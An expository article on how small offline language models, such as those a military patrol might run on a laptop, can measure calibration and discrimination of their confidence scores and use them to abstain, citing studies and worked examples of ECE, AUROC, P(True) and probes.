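# Calibration and Abstention in Small Language Models That Cannot Consult a Larger Model or an Analyst

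## What does it mean for a small model to know when it is wrong?

A small language model is a program that replies to text with text and fits on one local machine, such as a laptop or a computer in a vehicle. Armed forces want such models for places with no link to a data centre, or where an enemy may cut the link. Nobody outside can check the answers there, so the model's value depends on how often it is right and on whether it gives a usable sign that a particular answer is wrong. Researchers study that sign, and what to do with it, under the names calibration and abstention.

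A soldier on a patrol that has lost its radio link might type a truck's symptoms into a model on a laptop and ask whether the truck can go another forty kilometres with its coolant running hot. The model can answer, answer with a warning that it may be wrong, or decline. A confident wrong answer may lead the patrol to ruin the engine, while a needless refusal to commit deprives it of help it could have had.

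The case is close to current practice. *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a US Army trial in which soldiers put repair questions to an AI system that holds 200 to 250 digitized technical manuals. Early versions made up a lot of answers, so the developers had the AI navigate the manuals and pull text directly from them. When the system cannot help, a soldier can send the question to a civilian logistics representative, nearby or anywhere in the world, who replies by video or chat. Soldiers use the system through a web application, so a patrol without a connection would probably lose both the AI and the distant expert.

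A model that stays on the laptop avoids the first of those losses. It counts as small if it has up to about 14 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) ran eleven models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on one laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, with their weights rounded to save space. This cutoff is a convention, and some military products exceed it. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), a paper on a model for military users, lists vehicle maintenance among the tasks on which a local model can match one in the cloud, but the model it describes has 20 billion parameters.

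The second loss is reachback, which the *Military Dictionary* defines as the process of getting products, services, forces or equipment from organizations that are not deployed forward. For a question about a truck, reachback means asking a larger model in a data centre or an analyst at a headquarters.

Links fail in war for several reasons. In Ukraine, both sides have jammed radio and satellite communications, often cutting frontline units off from their headquarters, according to *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, by the think tank CSIS. A unit may also have to stay silent because enemy sensors can detect its antennas and generators. Ukrainian forces located and struck Russian headquarters at Chornobaivka after the posts had revealed themselves. Other links are intermittent or carry too little data to be useful. US forces have limited experience of these problems because,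 according to Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running*, they have spent much of the past two decades in the Middle East, against opponents who could not disrupt critical communications.

There is therefore demand for models that run locally. Defense One reported in *Smaller, easier, smarter* (2026) that officials at a special operations conference in Tampa in May 2026 asked for language models that need less computing power and for tools that work where there is no network. In October, *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026) presented an assistant that answers fighter pilots' questions from a tactics manual, using models of 8, 12 and 14 billion parameters with no network connection. The model had instructions to state explicitly when a question fell outside the chapter it had been given. All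 five test questions came from that chapter, so the trial could not show whether the model would follow this instruction.

### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are right. Because it describes performance over many questions, it doesn't help a soldier judge the particular answer on the screen. That requires a confidence score for each answer, a number between 0 and 1. The model may include this score in its reply, or software may compute it from the model's internal probabilities. Both kinds of score can be tested for the same two properties.

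Calibration is the match between the scores and the facts. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Written out, a model is perfectly calibrated if

P(right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

No finite test can check this for every possible p. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins, groups with similar confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of those gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

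ECE = sum over all bins b of (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

N is the number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, acc(b) the accuracy in that bin and conf(b) its average confidence. An ECE of 0 is perfect. Shen uses ten bins of equal width, but other choices can change the result.

Discrimination is the ability of the scores to put right answers above wrong ones, whatever the numbers happen to be. Its usual measure is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph, but there is an easier way to read it, which *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) spells out. Form every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, and count how often the right one has the higher confidence, with half credit for ties:

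AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

An uninformative score gets 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to get higher confidence than right ones.

Selective prediction puts the score to work: the system releases an answer if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise returns "don't know". Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe such a system by two quantities, which for a threshold τ (tau) come to

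coverage(τ) = answers with confidence of at least τ / all questions

selective risk(τ) = wrong answers with confidence of at least τ / answers with confidence of at least τ

Coverage is the share of questions that get an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If nothing passes the threshold, the risk is undefined. Raising the threshold lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged. Whether it also lowers the risk depends on discrimination. Geifman and El-Yaniv remark that, for this purpose, an ideal score need only rank the answers coherently, so its absolute values do not matter.

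### One hundred answers

Suppose two models each answer the same 100 questions and each gets 90 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. All its answers fall into one bin, where accuracy and average confidence are both 0.9, so its ECE is 0. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 90 × 10 = 900 pairs. Every pair is tied and counts as half, so the AUROC is 450/900, or 0.5.

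Model B attaches 0.7 to each right answer and 0.6 to each wrong one. The gap between confidence and accuracy is therefore 0.3 in the 0.7 bin and 0.6 in the 0.6 bin. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.33, which is very poor. But the right answer has the higher score in all 900 pairs, so the AUROC is 1.

With the threshold set at 0.65, Model B answers 90 questions, all correctly, and declines the ten it would have got wrong. Model A answers all 100 and makes ten errors. Raising A's threshold has no effect until it passes 0.9, when A declines every question. Making A decline half the questions at random wouldn't help either, because about five errors would remain among the 50 answers, the same 10% error rate as before.

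Model B's perfect ranking is invented, so another example, Model C, has scores that are only partly informative. Model C also gets 90 answers right, and it gives 0.7 to 80 of them and 0.6 to the other ten. It gives 0.7 to five of its ten wrong answers and 0.6 to the other five.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | ECE | AUROC | Coverage at 0.65 | Selective risk at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
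| A | 90 at 0.9 | 10 at 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 100% | 10% |
| B | 90 at 0.7 | 10 at 0.6 | 0.33 | 1 | 90% | 0% |
| C | 80 at 0.7, 10 at 0.6 | 5 at 0.7, 5 at 0.6 | 0.215 | 0.69 | 85% | 5.9% |

With Model C, the threshold cuts the number of wrong answers from ten to five but also discards ten right ones. Even this result is better than should be expected from small models that state their own confidence, since no AUROC exceeded 0.66 across Shen's eleven models and two sets of questions.

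A buyer who compared the three models by ECE alone would therefore choose the one that no threshold can improve. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar problem with a model that is right half the time. If every answer gets a score of 0.5, the ECE is a perfect 0. If right answers get 0.75 and wrong ones get 0.25, the ECE is 0.25, the worst of the four scoring schemes it compares, even though any threshold between the two values separates right from wrong answers perfectly. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With only two bins, split at 0.5, all of Model B's answers would fall in one bin with an average confidence of 0.69, and its ECE would drop from 0.33 to 0.21 with no change in the model.

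The Brier score, another common measure, does not settle the question either. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. Model A again scores better, with 0.09 to Model B's 0.117. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) explains that the Brier score combines calibration with resolution, which is the extent to which accuracy differs between groups of answers with different confidence. Model B has the highest resolution possible for a model with 90% accuracy and Model A has none, but B's calibration is bad enough to give it the worse score.

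B's bad calibration is easy to fix. A rule fitted on questions with known answers could turn every 0.7 into 1 and every 0.6 into 0, which would bring both B's ECE and its Brier score to 0. No such rule can help A, because its scores are all equal and would stay equal. Shen proves more generally that strictly increasing adjustments of the scores do not change the attainable combinations of coverage and risk, and concludes that calibration gives scores meaning but does not make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

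Calibration still helps in choosing a threshold. Someone had to test Model B to find that 0.65 was the right one. A user who took its scores at face value and wanted to be 90% sure would set the threshold at 0.9 and never get an answer. Calibration matters even more if the laptop in the truck takes the middle course of answering with a warning, because a soldier who reads "70%" on the screen has only that number to go by. Model A's warning would be accurate but the same for every answer. Without correction, Model B's warnings would cast doubt on answers that are always right and give better than even odds to answers that are always wrong.

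Real models show the same split between the two properties. Shen tested Gemma3-12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, on ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of grade-school science questions. It got 89.2% right, with an ECE of 0.068, but the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.509. This closely matches Model A, and a threshold on that confidence score would do little better than random selection.

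*Chinese Decision* (2026) reports a case closer to Model B. It compares related models of 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters on decisions in fields that include law and medicine. The largest model had the highest ECE but was still the best of the three for use with a confidence threshold. When each model dropped the fifth of its decisions in which it was least confident, accuracy on the rest was 92.53%, 93.24% and 94.72%, from the smallest model to the largest. Part of that lead reflects the largest model's higher overall accuracy, but its confidence also ranked its decisions better. A measure of excess risk that removes the effect of accuracy fell from 1.89% to 1.75% to 1.48% as model size increased.

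Different confidence scores for the same kind of task can also be similarly calibrated but differ in resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found ECEs of 0.036 for confidence that the model put into words, 0.037 for an internal signal and 0.043 for consensus in the model's behavior. Those differences are too small to distinguish from chance, but consensus had more than twice the resolution of the verbal score. The pooled figures come from somewhat different questions for each signal, so the direction of that difference is more reliable than the exact ratio. Training can also improve calibration without making confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter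 model with a reward for calibration, and its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise.

A model with good discrimination can still get few answers right, though. If a model answered 20 of 100 questions correctly and had an AUROC of 1, the right confidence threshold would screen out every wrong answer but leave 80 questions unanswered.

### Abstention and refusal

A language model abstains when it declines to answer because its answer is too likely to be wrong. This differs from refusing because a rule forbids the answer. If the soldier asks how to disable the truck's speed limiter, the model may refuse even though it could list the steps correctly. No rule forbids giving a bolt's tightening torque, but the model should abstain if the soldier asks for one on a vehicle that was not in its training data.

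Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, distinguishes abstention from refusal by what triggers each. A model abstains when its calibrated confidence falls below a threshold, and it refuses when a policy rules out the natural reply. He wants benchmarks to score the two separately, since a combined count would confuse caution about rules with awareness of error. More information or a better model can turn an abstention into a sound answer, but a refusal lasts until someone changes the policy.

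The definition of abstention is less settled. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes it from refusals over policy, safety or copyright, but counts any response that refrains from answering directly, including one that expresses uncertainty or answers only part of the question. By that standard, some answers with a warning are abstentions. Selective prediction is stricter, since the system either gives the answer or withholds it.

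Their benchmark also contains many questions that nobody could answer because a necessary detail is missing. For example, "How much oil does it take?" is unanswerable if the soldier has not named the vehicle. The useful reply is to ask which vehicle, and the soldier can answer that without any link.

### Where a declined question can go

Other declined questions need someone else to handle them, and work on selective prediction tends to assume that someone will. Shen's procedure sends them to a human. Geifman and El-Yaniv imagine a self-driving car that alerts its driver, who they hope is awake.

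When the patrol's model declines a question, the question can go to a larger model, a remote analyst, a person on the spot, or nowhere. Losing the link removes the first two options. A local network of radios and phones, of the kind the US Marines are evaluating, might still reach a mechanic two vehicles back, but that mechanic is already forward and so was never part of reachback. Otherwise, the patrol can ask only whoever is present, perhaps with a paper manual, and that person may know less about the fault than the model does. If there is no one to ask, the patrol decides as it would have without a laptop.

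Declining a question has a larger downside when no analyst can take it. With its threshold at 0.65, Model C in the truck declines fifteen questions in a hundred, ten of which it would have answered correctly. When the link is up, an analyst can take all fifteen, and the main drawback is delay. When the link is down and nobody at hand knows the truck, the patrol loses ten right answers to avoid five wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer would wreck an engine, but not if it would waste ten minutes.

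## Where does a confidence score come from?

A user who can only exchange text with a model has to ask it for a confidence score. If the model runs on the patrol's own laptop and the developer has released the weights, software on that laptop can also read the model's probabilities and activations.

### The probabilities of the words

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes a forward pass, a single run through the network that gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A confidence score built from these probabilities needs no extra passes, because the model already computes the probabilities when it writes the answer.

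The sequence probability is their product. For an answer of T tokens, w_1 to w_T, to a question x:

P_seq = P(w_1 | x) × P(w_2 | x, w_1) × … × P(w_T | x, w_1, …, w_(T−1))

Since no factor exceeds 1, long answers tend to get low scores. The length-normalized version corrects for this by taking the geometric mean:

P_norm = P_seq^(1/T)

Suppose the soldier with the hot truck asks why the engine oil has turned milky, and the model replies "Coolant in the oil". The probabilities, invented for this example, are 0.60 for "Coolant", 0.70 for "in", 0.95 for "the" and 0.90 for "oil". The sequence probability is 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.36, and the length-normalized probability is 0.36^(1/4) = 0.77.

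Neither number is the probability that coolant is the cause. After "Coolant", the model might give the remaining 0.30 to ending the reply there. The one-word answer would then have a probability of 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18. Adding the longer answer's 0.36 gives this diagnosis a probability of at least 0.54. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, illustrate the same problem with "Paris" and "It's Paris". Length normalization has a different weakness, because predictable words raise the score. If the model had opened with "The most likely cause here is", with each of those six words at 0.99, the normalized score would have risen from 0.77 to 0.90 with no change in the diagnosis.

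Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems because the answer is a single letter. Much of the evidence on token probabilities comes from such questions, but a patrol's questions rarely come with answer options.

Another score that needs no extra model runs is the lowest probability of any token in the answer, which is 0.60 in the example. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, used it to predict which mathematics problems Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, could solve. It reached 0.76 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to solvable and unsolvable problems. Untrained methods that judged the question before the model answered reached at most 0.57. Agreement among five answers, which takes much more computation, reached 0.78.

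### Asking the model about its answer

Software can read verbalized confidence from the text of the reply alone. Shen, for example, asked for an answer letter and a whole number in one reply, then divided the number by 100. This method adds a few tokens to the reply, or a second short reply if the software prompts for the number afterwards.

The stated numbers hardly vary. In Shen's tests the median was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both sets of questions, even where accuracy was close to guessing. Larger models' scores can vary even less. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 for a confidence from 0 to 100. On one benchmark more than 98% of its scores were 100, so no threshold could separate most of its answers from one another.

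A second method asks the model to judge its answer but ignores the reply and reads the probabilities behind it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, called the result P(True). The software shows the model the question and its proposed answer, asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and computes

P(True) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

This requires access to token probabilities and one more prompt, but the model only has to generate one token. If it assigns a probability of 0.72 to "A" and 0.08 to "B" for the milky oil, with the rest going to other tokens, P(True) is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. The same answer now has scores of 0.36, 0.60, 0.77 and 0.90. With a threshold of 0.65, the laptop would show the answer under two of these methods and withhold it under the other two, so a threshold chosen for one score may not suit another.

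Kadavath and colleagues found P(True) poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples, and suspected that models might be overconfident about their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested that suspicion on six models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model about each of the four options in a multiple-choice question, presenting the option once as the model's own earlier reply and once in the user's message. On average, P(True) was 0.158 higher when the option appeared as the model's own reply, and a stated percentage was 0.181 higher.

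That suggests a remedy that requires only rewording the prompt, so that the model's answer appears to be the user's proposal. This cut the ECE of P(True) by 0.252 for Gemma 3 4B but by only 0.002 for Qwen3 4B. It may improve calibration without improving discrimination.

P(True) does carry some information in a very small model. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, measured AUROCs of 0.57, 0.67 and 0.65 on three sets of questions for a model with 3 billion parameters. (The next section compares the signals across model sizes.)

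The "none of the above" variant gives the model a list of possible answers and adds that phrase as a last option. With four answers labelled A to D and the extra option labelled E,

P(none) = P(E) / (P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D) + P(E))

and a high value means low confidence. One pass is enough if the question comes with options. For an open question the software must first collect candidate answers, so this is no longer strictly a single-answer signal. Kapikiran and colleagues sampled four. On general academic questions, their 3-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.55 when the score was the probability of the option it picked, and 0.68 when the score was based on "none of the above".

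When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in an existing test with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was biased against choosing it. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a model that gives the option too little probability everywhere may still give it more when its answers are wrong.

### Reading the hidden activations

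A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations inside the network, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the simplest kind, a linear probe:

P(right | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer for the last token of the text, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Developers fit the weights w and the constant b on questions where they have already marked the model's answers right or wrong. The fitted probe adds one weighted sum to the passes the model already makes.

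A probe can predict whether a model will answer correctly before the model has written anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, read just after the question. Probes trained on general trivia predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions better than the models' stated confidence did. A model on a laptop could use such a probe to decline a question without using battery power to generate an answer.

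Probes often fail when the subject changes. An early related method, also from Kadavath and colleagues, added an output trained to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. It was more than a probe because they adjusted the entire 52-billion-parameter model along with it. Trained on trivia alone, it had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a story-completion task. Adding other tasks, including story completion, to the training raised the second figure to 0.853. *Not One Belief* (2026), reviewing earlier work, also reports poor transfer between datasets and warns that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the activations encode. An army that wanted a probe for vehicle repair would therefore probably need marked answers about vehicle repair.

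A probe may also learn little beyond what more easily obtained signals provide. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a probe on the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder had an AUROC of 0.677, against 0.703 for the probability of the model's own output. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, early in a model's reasoning, hidden activations added little across questions after accounting for question difficulty, although they could still separate two answers to the same question. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports a more worrying result for a patrol, which is that the probe failed to detect wrong answers caused by gaps in the model's capability more often than it failed to detect near misses.

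| Signal | Access needed | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence, length-normalized or lowest token probability | Token probabilities | None |
| Verbalized confidence | Text of the reply | A few tokens, or a second short reply |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One more prompt and one token |
| None of the above | Token probabilities | One more prompt and one token, plus sampled answers if the question has no options |
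| Probe | Hidden activations, and marked answers for training | One weighted sum |

### What instruction tuning does to the probabilities

Three of the five rows depend on token probabilities, which instruction tuning can distort. Developers first pre-train a base model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Instruction tuning then turns it into an assistant by training it on example dialogues, and usually also with rewards for replies that people or automatic graders prefer.

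In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that Anthropic's large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, while versions tuned with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated. To make the probabilities less extreme, they divided the raw scores behind them by a number called the temperature, set to 2.5. This simple change largely corrected the miscalibration on three tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) likewise described a highly calibrated base model that became clearly less calibrated after post-training.

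Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for why pre-training may produce calibrated confidence and preference tuning may weaken it. Pre-training penalizes a model according to the probability it gave to the actual next token. If a model were 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60%, shifting some probability away from its most likely answers would reduce that penalty. Training should make this simple correction, provided the model can predict from the question how its own answers will be distributed. Rewarding preferred replies creates no such pressure, and a model may earn more by concentrating its probability on the replies with the highest reward. Results from three related models with 7 billion parameters fit this account. The base model and one tuned only on example dialogues were better calibrated than one further tuned with Direct Preference Optimization, which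 trains a model to favour the preferred reply of a pair. These tests measured confidence as the share of 50 sampled answers with the same meaning, so they give only indirect evidence about the probability of a single answer.

Tuning a model on example dialogues may also harm its calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) finds overconfidence after this kind of tuning and relates it to the difference between the tuning data and the test questions.

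Tuning can severely damage calibration in small models. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared base and tuned versions on a hard multiple-choice benchmark. ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.66 for Gemma 3 1B, from 0.02 to 0.53 for the 12B version and from 0.06 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy changed by three percentage points or less in each case, so the higher ECE came mainly from a change in confidence. On another hard benchmark, average confidence rose from about 40% before tuning to over 90% after.

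Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of tuning from that of the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. On average, tuning added 0.131 to ECE and the template added another 0.027, so dropping the template would undo only a small part of the increase. Hu and colleagues reduced ECE more by averaging the weights of the base and tuned models, which requires no training. For Llama 3.1 8B, a blend close to the tuned model cut ECE on one benchmark from 0.198 to 0.074 with about the same accuracy, but the right blend was harder to find for the smallest models.

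Inflated probabilities can still rank answers usefully. In four instruction-tuned models, Kumaran found AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence the models stated as a number. The smallest of those models had 27 billion parameters, so the result is only weak evidence about models small enough to run on a laptop.

### Does confidence drive abstention?

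So far, software outside the model has compared the score with a threshold. Telling the model to decline when it is unsure would be simpler, but that works only if the model's own confidence affects its decision. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested this in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, 2026).

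The experiment had four phases. In the first, the models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, to measure their confidence without the option to abstain. In the second, they answered the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. In the third, the researchers altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B while it answered. In the fourth, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which varied from 0 to 100%.

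For GPT-4o, a 0.1 increase in first-phase confidence was associated with a drop of about 12 percentage points in the probability of abstaining. This is a regression estimate, not the effect of an intervention. Confidence was a much stronger predictor of abstention than question difficulty, with a standardized effect about ten times as large.

The causal evidence comes from the third phase. The researchers took the difference between Gemma's average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions and added it to, or subtracted it from, the activations on new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence. However, the researchers defined confidence here as the gap between the best answer's probability and that of the abstention option. The difference in activations therefore already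 contained some of the model's tendency to abstain, which may explain part of the change in abstention.

A model that abstains when its confidence is low can still abstain on many questions it would have got right. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. With the fifth option, it abstained on 56.6%, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. Per hundred questions, it gave up about 34 right answers to avoid about 23 wrong ones, which is worse for a patrol with nobody else to ask unless errors do serious harm.

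Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after the researchers allowed for token probabilities, but it was worse at identifying right answers. Kumaran found in a follow-up that stated confidence predicted a model's later choice to commit or abstain better than it predicted correctness. A soldier who reads "90%" may mainly be learning how likely the model is to commit to its answer.

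It is much less clear whether any of this holds for small models. The study's smallest model had 27 billion parameters. Even among models this large, the researchers dropped Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions, and Gemma 3 27B largely failed to follow the instructed thresholds until they reworded the prompt. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues provide correlational evidence for smaller models, starting at 7 billion parameters. They found that "I don't know" replies were strongly associated with low probe scores.

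A less encouraging result comes from *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which told models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer and let them abstain for zero. The models included Gemma-3n-E4B, which Google built for phones and laptops. Across the models, raising the penalty to as much as 100 points hardly changed how often they abstained, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence made little difference. On very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, Gemma-3n averaged −0.862 on a scale that divides points by the penalty. When software applied the appropriate threshold to the model's stated confidence to decide when to abstain, the average rose to −0.295, still below the 0 it would have scored by declining every question.

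### When the score is missing

A rule outside the model needs a confidence score for every answer, and very small models do not always supply one. Shen asked eleven models to reply in a fixed format: a letter, a comma and a number. Ten of them followed the format in more than 96% of replies and gave a usable confidence score in more than 99%. Llama 3.2 1B followed it in only 27.7%. A more lenient program, which looked for a valid letter and an unambiguous number elsewhere in the reply, brought the share of that model's replies with a usable score to 71.6%.

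The remaining 28.4% had no confidence score. Shen counted replies with an answer but no confidence score towards accuracy and left them out of the calibration figures, so the ECE and AUROC for this model describe only the replies that had a score. Software in the field has to handle every question. If it declines whenever the score is missing, coverage cannot exceed 71.6% at any threshold, and with the strict program the limit would be 27.7%. If it shows the answer anyway, more than a quarter of replies go unchecked.

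The loss matters little for this model because it got only about a quarter of the questions right. A more accurate model with the same fault would lose more correct answers. Software could enforce the format by allowing only digits where the number belongs, but the resulting number may not be informative. Token probabilities are a better fallback if the software can read them, because they come with every reply, whatever its format. They would need their own threshold.

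## Are smaller models worse at judging their own answers?

Llama 3.2 1B, the model that so often left out its confidence score, is also one of the smallest that Shen tested. That fits a common view that the fewer parameters a language model has, the worse it judges its own answers. A model that a patrol carries on a laptop makes more mistakes than one in a data centre and, if this view is right, also gives less warning of them.

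Several studies support this view. Kadavath and colleagues compared four of their own models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Calibration on the multiple-choice questions of BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tests, improved with size, as did the models' ability to judge answers they had proposed themselves. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, cite several later studies that agree. They tested 11 models themselves and mostly confirmed the trend, but found it weaker. They attribute the difference to earlier studies often using only one kind of confidence score. None of their models of known size had fewer than 7 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the smallest models.

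### Larger image classifiers were more overconfident

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that larger image classifiers tended to make fewer mistakes but had substantially higher ECE. They trained networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. They first varied the number of layers, keeping 64 filters in each, and then varied the number of filters in a 14-layer network.

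Guo and colleagues base their explanation on the training penalty, which depends on the probability the network gave to the correct category. Once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by becoming more confident. A larger network can take this further, and it is then too confident about new images as well. During one phase of training a 110-layer network, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the penalty on those images rose. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved that capacity was the cause.

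Later results on images are mixed. Xia and colleagues count *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) among the studies in which calibration improved with size. But *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) found an ECE of 0.013 for a classifier with 22,000 parameters and 0.110 for one with 1.2 million, although the smaller one got only 42% of images right and the larger one 72%. The paper attributes the small network's low ECE mainly to its average confidence happening to match its accuracy. Its confidence was still somewhat informative, averaging 0.57 on right answers and 0.32 on wrong ones.

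Guo's explanation probably does not apply to pre-training, where language models see too much text to fit it almost perfectly. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by agreement among sampled answers. They found that base models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they replied in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compared base models' uncertainty while writing with their prediction error on real text. The mismatch was similar at all sizes for ordinary text, but for code it seemed to shrink as models grew. However, soldiers would be using instruction-tuned models, and tuning affects calibration.

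### Stated confidence stays put while accuracy changes

Shen's eleven models were all instruction-tuned and gave their confidence as a number. They answered 1,271 science questions from ARC-Challenge and 617 questions from TruthfulQA, which are written so that a common misconception leads to a wrong answer. Eight of the eleven models appear here.

| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
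|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.538 | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.519 |
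| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 | 23.7% | 0.675 | 0.489 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.640 |

Accuracy rises with model size in every family, and ECE almost always falls. On these figures, smaller models seem much worse at judging their own answers, as is commonly thought.

Median stated confidence lay between 0.80 and 1.00 at every model size, so the larger models did not hedge more. Shen concludes that calibration improves with size because accuracy rises towards that nearly fixed level.

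We can estimate how much this explains by calculating what the ECE would be if every answer were given a confidence of 90%, regardless of the model's own number. It would equal the difference between 0.9 and the model's accuracy. For the five Qwen models on TruthfulQA, from smallest to largest, that gives 0.68, 0.47, 0.31, 0.21 and 0.12. The measured values are 0.63, 0.41, 0.39, 0.21 and 0.13. A fixed confidence would therefore have produced nearly the same improvement with size, without using any information about the answers.

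Size therefore affects ECE mostly through accuracy, and a harder test can cancel its effect. Qwen2.5 7B got 69.2% right on TruthfulQA with an ECE of 0.211, while Qwen2.5 1.5B got 66.5% right on ARC with an ECE of 0.210. This link between accuracy and ECE does not hold for all confidence scores. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between the two across the tasks in BIG Bench. They used the probabilities that base models gave to the answer letters, which can drop when a task is hard.

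If a model's confidence scores are too high by a roughly constant amount, a rule fitted after training should be able to correct them. Shen fitted such a rule for each model and test, using 200 questions with known answers. On ARC, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen's ECE fell from 0.497 to 0.022, while the 14-billion-parameter model's went from 0.023 to 0.033. On TruthfulQA, the corrected figures were 0.060 and 0.071, so the small model was no longer worse calibrated on either test. The corrected scores were not very useful, though, because a model with an AUROC of 0.522 ends up with a score of about one in three for nearly every answer.

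Poor discrimination is the more serious problem because no such rule can fix it. In Shen's tests, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters had AUROCs close to 0.5. Some of this weakness is unavoidable. Gemma 3 1B got about a quarter of the questions right, the same as guessing among four options, and no confidence score can distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones.

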